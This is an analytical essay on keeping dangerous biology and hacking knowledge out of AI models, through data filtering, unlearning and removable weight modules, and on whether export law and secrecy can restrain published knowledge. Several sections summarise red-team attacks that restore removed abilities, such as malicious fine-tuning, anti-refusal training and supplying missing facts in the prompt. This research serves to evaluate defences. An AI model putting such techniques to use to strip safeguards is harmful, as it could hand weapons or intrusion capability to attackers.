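A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training changes how the model behaves but leaves the knowledge in its weights, so fine-tuning can make that knowledge accessible again.

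In unlearning, the developer adjusts the weights after pretraining to make the model bad at a chosen subject. One method trains the model to make random predictions on text about that subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried this on a model with 800 million weights and found that a little fine-tuning restored most of what it had lost. The unlearning had apparently suppressed the knowledge without removing it from the weights.

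Data filtering keeps dangerous documents out of pretraining, so the model has no hidden knowledge to recover and an attacker has to teach it the subject. In modular training, a newer idea, the model learns from everything, but the developer steers the sensitive material into a separate group of weights. The developer can then delete those weights from the public version and keep them for trusted users.

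### Training a model without the dangerous papers

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering by training several language models from scratch on different versions of the same text. The team came from Britain's AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, which later signed the openness letter. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

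The filter worked in two stages. The team had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 scientific papers on subjects related to biological weapons, and the first stage flagged any pretraining document that contained at least two of these terms. More than 91% of the documents passed this check. A classifier trained on labelled examples then assessed the flagged documents, and the team kept those it judged harmless. Both stages together added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The team also tried a cruder filter that removed every flagged document without using the classifier, which cut 8.4% of the pretraining collection.

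The team measured what the models had lost by asking them questions about subjects close to biological weapons, using only questions whose answers are not themselves dangerous. It dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version.

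| Score | No filter | Keywords only | Keywords, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Weapons-related biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. In multiple choice, they kept more than half of their advantage over chance, though some of that may be skill at guessing, since always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original form of the test. General ability hardly changed, and the more careful filter did almost as well as the crude one at keeping dangerous knowledge out.

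The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens from papers on the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps, each a single adjustment of the weights, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred. One of the best earlier safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. It performed about as well as filtering until the model was trained further, and even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it. Honest users fine-tune open-weight models all the time, so they could undo such a safeguard by accident.

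O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this gives. Ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who can afford that can probably afford more. They think finding good training material would be harder. The benchmark and document collections they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody has established how much of that material an attacker would need.

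Filtering training data failed when the prompt contained the missing information. Researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well, using facts from the abstracts that they had not learned in training. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied text together.

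One argument is that a person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model. This is a good argument when the person is a trained biologist, but it is less reassuring when the person is a novice, who might find the paper and need a model to explain it.

### What the filter took with it

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how many harmless documents their filters removed, but they looked at a few at random and concluded that the rate of overblocking was probably high. Even the version with the classifier removed a paper on Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients and a report on why the body rejects lung transplants. It also removed a news story about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and an article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic.

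Losing the medical papers, unlike losing the basketball article, might do harm that the tests were not designed to show. To check whether harmless biology had survived, the team used school and college questions but left out virology and medical genomics, because those subjects overlapped too much with the ones it was trying to remove. This was sensible, since a fall in the virology score would have been partly intended, but it means the finding of no damage applies only to subjects less closely related to the removed material. A hospital laboratory that wants help with hepatitis can't tell from these results how much worse the filtered model would be.

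The models were also small and weak by current standards. Even without a filter, they answered fewer than half of the dangerous-subject questions correctly, so there was little knowledge to remove. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the general biology it had kept. O'Brien and colleagues left that question to later work.

### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI carried out before it released gpt-oss. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars for computing, but not enough to train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without harming its other abilities. They then trained it on biology problems while giving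 it web access.

On average, the altered model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two scored about the same. The altered model answered written biology questions very well but did worse than human experts at finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

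The study also happens to test weak filtering. OpenAI had removed some material on weapons from the training data and cut several biology collections roughly in half. It did not halve them for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well in biology, so the halving had no clear effect. This may be because the important facts appear in many papers, and half of the papers still contain most of them. A filter has to remove nearly every copy of a fact, which is one reason O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much.

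Wallace and colleagues did not try further pretraining the model on the removed documents, which they acknowledge might have made it more dangerous. Their worst case may therefore understate the danger.

### Leaving viruses out of a genome model

Evo 2, a model announced in February 2025, learned from more than 128,000 genomes instead of text, and its largest version has 40 billion weights, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*. Such models may help doctors understand the 98% of human DNA that does not code for proteins. Evo 2's developers deliberately left out of its training data the viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants.

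Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested this exclusion in a version with seven billion weights. They fine-tuned the model on some viruses and checked whether it could then predict the genetic sequences of others. After less than an hour of training on one high-end chip, it predicted a closely related species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. The exclusion was more effective for more distantly related viruses. Much longer training improved predictions by about 20% in one virus family, though they were still worse than for the harmless DNA, and made no significant difference in another.

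The team also tested whether the model could predict the effect of a mutation, which is closer to what an attacker would want. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship, fine-tuning raised the model's score from 0.03 to 0.16. That was close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses. Evo 2 seems to have contained some useful information even before fine-tuning. By analysing the model's internal signals, without retraining it, the researchers could predict mutation effects about as well as with an unfiltered model.

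The exclusion was therefore fairly easy to undo, at least for this purpose. But 0.16 is a poor score, and ESM 2, which was trained without the exclusion, did little better. The result is stronger evidence that the barrier was weak than that the model became dangerous without it. An attacker would still have to make the virus in a laboratory.

Filtering may have worked less well here than in *Deep Ignorance* because living things share so much of their biology. A model that learns the general patterns of genes and proteins also learns much about viruses, which depend on the same machinery. Related viruses resemble each other even more closely, so removing certain species from the data would offer little protection if their relatives stayed in.

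The exclusion hinders virologists. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* notes that biosafety concerns, along with technical problems, have limited the use of models such as Evo in their field. It presents LucaVirus, a model built specifically for viruses. Researchers thus found another way to get the missing ability, and a malicious user might do the same.

### Controlling the data as well as the model

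Wei and colleagues could restore the missing knowledge because the data were public. Filtering one model does not stop anyone from downloading what its developer left out, so some proposals would control the most sensitive biological data directly, in tiers. Most data would stay open. Researchers would register to use somewhat sensitive data, and only vetted researchers could use the most sensitive, perhaps on secure computers that prevented them from taking copies away. The strictest tier would cover data that link a specific change in a pathogen to a dangerous effect, such as faster spread or resistance to vaccines.

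How much this would restrict depends on whether the rule covers genetic sequences or only measurements of what they do. For example, the collection that Wei and colleagues assembled contains more than 10.2 million sequences from viruses found in people, 156,178 measurements of the effects of mutations, and 369 records of how deadly various flu strains were in mice. A rule covering only the measurements would restrict 1.5% of these records, while one that also covered sequences would restrict all of them, including data that health authorities need for tracking outbreaks. The strict tier should be much less than 1.5% of all biological data, since most biology has nothing to do with human viruses.

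The share of documents removed also depends on how carefully someone defines what to remove. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* all had the same target, but the strictest removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and the loosest removed 0.9%. A hastily written data rule could easily resemble the strictest filter.

Some researchers already restrict access to dangerous knowledge. Anyone who wants the collection of papers behind the *Deep Ignorance* tests must apply for it, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents their filter had removed. Because their models can work from supplied text, they also suggest that the provider of a closed model could filter the model's training data and connect the model to a restricted database only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory could then get answers drawn from the database, while other users would have only the filtered model, which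 had never learned that information.

Tiers would work best for data that nobody has published yet, and would do little about the millions of sequences that people have already downloaded. They could also make dangerous training sets more expensive to assemble, which O'Brien and colleagues think is the most important obstacle.

### Filtering a skill: Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to remove the ability to hack from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model had become steadily better at attacking software as its later training continued, though nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the ability to security material scattered through the general training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

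Moonshot then ran a comparison that few developers have published. It tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. Each version was allowed three attempts at an attack that could run any program on the target. The version trained without filtering succeeded in 90.5% of the tasks and the released version in 81%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had managed 33.3%. Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

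The practical effect on attackers is probably smaller than the 9.5-point difference. If an attacker can try three flaws, needs only one to work, and faces the average odds on each independently, the unfiltered model would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time and the filtered model 99.3% of the time. Attackers can also switch to another open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of the tasks by Moonshot's own count.

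Filtering might hurt defenders more than attackers. Security teams also write attacks, to prove that a flaw is real and needs urgent repair, and they have to deal with every flaw they find. If the test reflects defensive work reasonably well, the filtered model would fail on 19 of 100 such flaws, and the unfiltered one on nine or ten. Maier's account of the launch includes no score for defensive work for either version. Moonshot could settle this by giving both versions the same faulty code and counting how many flaws each found and correctly repaired.

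Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid advancing what the best models, open or closed, could do in hacking. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, but it did not claim to have made the model harmless. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot's standard for release, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, changes as other models improve.

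Kimi K3 is some evidence that a model's hacking ability can lag behind its general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model did so badly at exploits. A model trained on another model's answers presumably doesn't learn what those answers leave out. But the gap did not last. The next release, after much more practice and with the security material removed, was far better at exploits than K3.

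### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a developer that wanted one version for virologists and another for the public would have to train two models. Few developers could afford to do that at the frontier. Roland and colleagues, at the research company AE Studio and at Anthropic, tried to produce both versions from one training run.

A method called GRAM adds small groups of extra weights, called modules, to each layer of the model, with one module for each sensitive subject. The virology module learns from every virology paper in the training data, while the shared weights learn from only some of them, about half in the main experiment. Letting the shared weights learn from more papers makes the full model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge in the model after the developer deletes the module. With four modules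 that can each be on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

The researchers scored each version by how far through training an ordinary model must be to predict text equally well. In a first trial on children's stories, a small model scored 95% on the topics it was meant to retain, compared with 96% for separately filtered models. On stories about deadlines, a topic it was meant to forget, it scored 61% and the filtered model 65%. Even a model that has never seen such stories can predict much of their text, because most of it is ordinary English.

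They then trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering and left general performance almost unchanged. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, GRAM removed much more of the targeted knowledge than filtering did. Its models reached 60% of normal progress on the forgotten subjects, against 85% with filtering. A filter lets the whole model learn from any unlabelled document, whereas much of what GRAM learned from such documents seems to have gone into the right module anyway. Real training collections are too large to label perfectly, so this may be GRAM's main advantage.

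GRAM's resistance to attack is less certain. It withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the test used only half a million tokens, around 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. GRAM's developers expect that a larger effort would recover some of the knowledge from either a GRAM model or a filtered one. They tested models of up to five billion weights and found that removal worked better as size increased, but they trained the two largest sizes only once each. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 600 times larger than the biggest of them. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic describes the results as preliminary and says that no Claude model uses the method and that it is not sure any ever will.

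In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. The developer would have to delete the modules before publishing the weights, because anyone who received them could switch them on. It could publish the reduced model and keep the full one on its own servers for approved users. A hospital could then run most of the model privately, but a virologist with confidential data would have to choose between privacy and the virology module. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) extends the approach to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text. Kimi K3 has this design, so the extension could matter for the largest open-weight models.

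### Facts in biology and skill in hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific facts because they are precise and a model learns them from a small number of documents. Removing those documents keeps the model from learning the facts. Rudeness takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text, and earlier studies that removed toxic text from training data sometimes produced models that were easier to push into bad behaviour.

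Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is of this factual kind. Scientists usually have to discover in a laboratory which mutations help a virus spread, and a model that was not trained on the results will have difficulty deducing them. Laboratory troubleshooting depends less on such facts, and general reasoning probably helps more with it.

Hacking depends much more on general skill. A model that understands code well enough can find a flaw by reading the program. When Epoch AI's team attacked Firefox, they gave GLM 5.3 the public fixes, and the model worked out the rest of the attack. A filter on biology text fails if the user supplies what is missing, and in hacking the user nearly always does, because the text the model needs is the program under attack.

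OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss supports the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, and its scores barely changed. In simulated networks, it solved nothing without hints. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools and abandoned good approaches too early. Developers are working to correct these faults in their models because the same faults hinder office work and programming. As developers succeed, the models should also get better at hacking, regardless of what the filter has removed.

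GRAM's success with cybersecurity does not contradict this, because the researchers measured how well the model predicted the text of security papers, and a model that predicts such text poorly can still be good at breaking into computers.

Even in biology, filtering removes useful virology along with harmful virology, while keeping other subjects. But relatively few people need advanced virology from a model, and a government or company could vet them and give them another way to get it. Far more people need a model that can find flaws in software, including anyone who has to keep a program safe.

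## Whether law or secrecy can hold back published knowledge

Even if a developer filters every dangerous paper out of a model's training data, anyone can still read the papers or train another model on them. Governments have sometimes tried to stop authors from publishing such work. Critics often call this futile. They may mean that nobody can take back knowledge once it is public, which is almost always true. Or they may mean that secrecy fails even before publication, because someone will leak the knowledge or work it out again. Disputes over the hydrogen bomb, encryption and bird flu give only mixed support to this second claim.

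### The hydrogen bomb article

Early in 1979, a small left-wing magazine called The Progressive planned to publish an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had taken only five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He had pieced the design together over six months by visiting weapons plants and interviewing government employees, with official permission. The Department of Energy asked a federal court to stop the article under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified document.

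Judge Robert Warren granted the order on 28 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he found that the article contained ideas essential to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. He thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, noting that only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". He relied mainly on the "disparity of risk", arguing that a later court could correct a mistake that harmed the press, but nobody could correct one that led to a nuclear war.

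The design became public within the year. A physicist at a government laboratory swore that any competent colleague could derive it from an encyclopedia article. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the shelves of the Los Alamos library, because officials had declassified it by mistake. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, worked out a cruder design from public sources and described it in a letter to a senator. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case, and Morland's article appeared in November.

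The order delayed one article by about six months, and the lawsuit may have revealed more than the article did. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's design was basically right, something nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. The editors of The Progressive wrote that trying to suppress the article had disclosed "far more technical information" than the article.

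Secrecy still protected some nuclear knowledge. In the Wisconsin Project's *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case*, a speaker at a conference on the case argued that the problem had become how to keep bomb designs secret, and pointed out that Libya had bought a workable one. The design was for an ordinary atomic bomb, whose basic principles had been public for decades, but Libya probably would not have paid for it if the engineering details had been public too.

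### Encryption on disk and on paper

Until late 1996, the United States classed most strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. By then the knowledge had already spread abroad, because academics had been publishing the main methods since the 1970s. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon appeared on foreign computers. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then closed the case without charges.

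The rules also treated the same code differently in print and on disk. The State Department did not control the export of a book containing encryption code, but it decided that the engineer Philip Karn needed a licence to export the same code on a diskette. Karn challenged the decision in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996) and lost in the district court. Others used the exemption for books to export the code for PGP legally. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned about 6,000 printed pages of it and rebuilt the program.

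Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption method called Snuffle as a graduate student, had more success in court. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing rules violated the right to free speech. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules burdened scientific expression by requiring a licence before publication, gave officials unlimited discretion, and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion to let a larger panel rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. In January 2000, before the rehearing could take place, the government relaxed the rules so that anyone could post encryption source code online after notifying the government.

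Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the internet for a course on computers and the law. His case led to the ruling that still stands. In April 2000, another appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that code also performs functions, and that a government may regulate it for that reason if it has a substantial interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. It sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed.

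People still draw opposite lessons from these cases. Gomes treats the protection of code as a constitutional barrier to restricting weights, while Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* states that the debates of the 1990s settled that governments can control intangible code. Each is partly right. Source code received some protection, but the government changed its rules before a final judgment could decide how much.

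The controls did affect ordinary products. American companies often sold foreign customers software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995, a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computing time. The controls probably helped intelligence agencies read the messages of people who relied on their software's built-in security, but anyone with something serious to hide could get PGP. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption, which exposed American users too.

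### The redacted flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu viruses they had made transmissible between ferrets. That December, the board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that Science and Nature publish the conclusions but omit the methods and the list of mutations. The board could not compel the journals, but both held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the full versions to researchers and health authorities who needed them.

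Officials did not find a way in time to share the details only with selected people. They would have had to decide quickly who qualified in dozens of countries, and then trust all of those people not to pass the details on. Export law was also an obstacle, because details that only selected foreign scientists could see would not count as published. Fouchier had already described his main results at a conference in Malta before the dispute began.

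A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Supporters argued that health officials needed to know the mutations to recognise dangerous strains in the wild. In March, the American board reviewed revised versions, which made clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The papers came out in May and June.

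The Netherlands went further than the United States and required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to Science. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. European rules exempt basic scientific research, but a Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, deciding that work with a practical aim fell outside the exemption. That reading could deny the exemption to much medical science. An appeals court set the ruling aside two years later without settling the main issue.

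The attempt to redact the papers delayed publication by about half a year, made the papers clearer and led to a new American policy of reviewing such research earlier. The mutations were still published, but they do not seem to have become widely known before then. The secrecy ended because the board changed its mind, so nobody can tell how long it would have lasted otherwise.

### Leaks, rediscovery and recall

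Of these cases, only the encryption rules were mainly meant to control something already public, and they did not stop anyone determined to get it. The order against The Progressive came before publication and failed because much of the information was available to anyone who looked hard enough. The flu papers contained results from two specialised laboratories that an amateur could not have reproduced from published sources. Whether secrecy before publication works therefore depends a good deal on how many other people could make the same discovery.

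Secrecy can also become useless without a leak, because others can make the same discovery. Mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, invented public-key encryption in the early 1970s. It lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept the invention secret until 1997, but American academics invented it independently and published it in 1976.

AI models can leak, and competitors can match them. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. A company that keeps weights on its own servers has to trust far fewer people, but it cannot stop a rival from training an equally good model. A rule against publishing one model can protect that model's weights, but governments would have to restrict every developer who could build a model with the same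 abilities to hold those abilities back.

Published weights are also more useful to a stranger than Morland's article was. Its readers still needed nuclear material, factories and a team of scientists to build a bomb, while someone who downloads a trained model needs only hardware to run it. A paper on a better training method is closer to Morland's article, because its readers still have to find the computing power to train a model. This is a reason to control the release of weights before controlling research papers, though a method that greatly reduced the computing power needed for training would weaken that reason.

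### Why published research is outside the export rules

American policy has favoured open science since the Cold War. In 1985, after officials tried to keep Soviet scientists away from some university work, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It provides that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government should classify the research, so that scientists know what is restricted. It should not otherwise restrict how federally funded scientists carry out or report fundamental research unless a statute requires it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

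The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It excludes proprietary research and product development. A federally funded university study of how language models deceive people would normally qualify, but a secret training method at OpenAI would not. The protection is limited because a president can replace a directive without Congress's approval. A government can also refuse to fund research it dislikes, as the 2026 ban on funding some virus experiments shows.

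Export law has a similar principle. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods and technical information with both civilian and military uses. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that these regulations exclude "published" information and fundamental research, and that the State Department's stricter rules on military technology exclude information in the public domain. To qualify, information must be generally available to the public, so a company's confidential files are not excluded. A model trained only on public data might also combine facts into something new that the rules do control.

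The exclusion makes sense for a scientific article, since requiring a licence to send an American journal to France would protect nothing. It makes less sense for model weights. If the government controlled their export, a company might need a licence to send them to a single partner in Singapore, but not to post them online for everyone.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted published weights because the Commerce Department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since there was little point in controlling the export of an ability that anyone could download.

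Gomes compares controlling exports while weights are public to restricting access to a factory whose blueprints are online. The comparison understates the problem, because people who download weights get the product as well as the blueprints. But the rule's exemption for published weights was defensible in January 2025, when no published model was known to have reached the rule's threshold. It would have been harder to defend after the releases of 2026.

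The weights provisions never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Former official Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk in June 2026 that the Trump administration was still not enforcing the controls on models. According to the Harvard Law Review, the rule would have created the control category for weights. That category was therefore an unlikely legal basis for the June 2026 order restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models.

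The Commerce Department could write a new rule covering published weights. It did something similar in 1996, when it took over the encryption controls and refused to apply the usual exemption to source code posted online. That refusal led to the rulings for Bernstein and Junger, and a new rule on weights would probably be challenged in court too.

### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, an order or licensing rule that stops someone from publishing rather than penalizing them afterwards. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights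 are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

The case against treating weights as speech is based on their function. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly work as instructions for a machine. People don't read the three trillion weights of a Moonshot model to learn the company's views. Interpretability researchers do study weights, but they do it to understand how a model works, much as a biologist studies a cell, rather than to read a message.

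The opposite view, set out in a Lawfare essay, is that language models are models of expression and have a good claim to be "pure speech". A restriction on them would then have to pass the strictest constitutional test, which requires a rule to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. According to the essay, legislators could still regulate AI systems if they were precise about what they were regulating.

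The law protects music files even though they are unreadable too, so a better reason to treat weights differently is that someone chose what is on a recording. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, gives the example of a chatbot that names Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone at OpenAI might reject. It is hard to call this a message from one person to another. But developers do choose some of what a model will say, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its case partly on a right to editorial control. It also relies on the public's right to information, which does not depend on whether a machine has opinions.

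The right to receive information could apply to Chinese models. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The ruling relied on the rights of the American readers, so the foreign authors did not need any. If weights count as speech, Americans who want to download a Chinese model such as Kimi could make a similar argument against a ban.

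A court might well rule differently on different restrictions on weights. A rule on models that can break into hospital networks would concern what the models do, and the government would have a fair chance of defending it under the reasoning in Junger's case. A rule that kept a model off the market because of its answers about elections would look like censorship, even if officials enforced it with the same kind of licence.

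Research papers have a much stronger claim to protection. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They call the classification of AI research a classic prior restraint, and limits on releasing open models an administrative one. On this reading, the law would make it easier to restrict a finished model than the ideas behind it, which is the opposite of what supporters of a research halt need. Mark and Scher's view carries some weight because Scher works at MIRI, which wants governments to halt some of this research.

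### What a licensing system would need

The failures of earlier licensing systems suggest which safeguards are needed. Fletcher's objections to the encryption rules came up again in a 2017 challenge to the State Department's rules on military technical data. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Rosenberg and Cushing (2017) told the Supreme Court that officials could refuse a licence for any reason, faced no meaningful deadline and did not have to defend their decisions before a judge. They were writing as advocates, but licensing rules for model weights would be easy to challenge if they had the same features.

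The Supreme Court set out the opposite model in a 1965 film censorship case. A censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court and prove that it is unprotected, and any restraint before the court rules must be brief. For model weights, this would mean a published definition of the abilities that require a licence, a fixed time for testing, written reasons for any refusal and a prompt ruling by a judge. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could publish.

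The deadline is an uncomfortable safeguard because a slow agency could allow a dangerous model to be released by default. Without it, though, the agency could delay a harmless model's release indefinitely. The government could reduce both risks by testing models while developers are still training them and by giving the agency enough staff.

Secret evidence would be harder to handle. When The Progressive asked Warren to lift his order, he answered in a classified opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. A developer that failed a classified hacking test could face the same problem. It would need at least a lawyer with a security clearance and a cleared technical expert who could repeat the test, and even they might not be allowed to tell the company what had gone wrong.

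Licensing also has to be narrow. In *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, government lawyers warned that a broad licence requirement for technical data would probably be unconstitutional. A law that punished people after they had exported the data could cover far more conduct. This preference for later punishment suits most speech, because the threat deters people without letting officials decide what they publish. It works poorly for model weights, because punishing someone for releasing them doesn't recover the copies.

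Warren's argument about unequal risks could fill that gap, but it needs limits. If the mere possibility of catastrophe justified a restraint, officials could stop almost any paper on biology or computing. Warren was applying a statute about a particular weapon, and nobody doubted that the weapon worked. A government trying to block a model's release would have a stronger case with a law from Congress and test results showing a specific, severe danger than with a general fear of what AI might become.

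### Where export controls can act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The clearest chokepoints come before publication, when a government can require a company to get a licence to send unreleased weights to a foreign partner or let foreign staff copy them, and can control the chips developers need to train the next model.

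Requiring a licence for private transfers does not restrict a company that plans to publish, unless the government also removes the exemption for published information. Chip controls affect medical and commercial models as well as dangerous ones. American rules on exporting weights do not apply to a model that Moonshot trained and released in China.

Tech Policy Press asks what would count as the export when anyone can use a hosted model from anywhere: the weights, the computation or the ability itself. Whatever the answer, the company hosting the model can comply with a rule on access by refusing requests.

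### When the controls obstruct safety testing

Controls that apply before publication can also restrict the people who check whether publication is safe. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, experts have to prompt it for dangerous answers and record them. Many of the best experts are not American. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American sharing such prompts with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, which counts as an export to Canada.

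A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. A company can delay its release, use only American testers or risk breaking the law. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that some will test less instead. The exclusion for published information helps little, because a responsible company keeps its most alarming results confidential, and the rules control confidential results.

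The difficulty varies with the type of information. The Commerce Department lets companies share many biological technologies without a licence if the recipients come from the 43 members of the Australia Group, which works to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Most Western allies belong, so these rules may cause few problems for a team of Americans, Canadians and Britons. The State Department's rules on agents adapted for military use are much stricter. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover biological agents.

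American testers may face legal risk too. The Commerce Department's rules forbid Americans anywhere from providing a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that testing a model in good faith should not count as such a service, but they want the government to confirm it because a tester who misjudges the rules could go to prison.

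The article does not describe a test that the rules delayed or weakened, so the size of the problem is uncertain. In a submission to the White House in October 2025, OpenAI did list export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorization to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A company has an interest in fewer rules, but OpenAI was asking to do more testing with less paperwork.

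Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep the controls, which also give companies a reason to test their models, because a developer might be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gave controlled information to a foreign user. Bloomfield and colleagues propose quick, clear guidance and a narrow exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. The exemption might cover only foreign experts from low-risk countries. A specialist from Brazil, which is outside the Australia Group, could then still need a licence to help test a model that people in Brazil could use on the day of its release.

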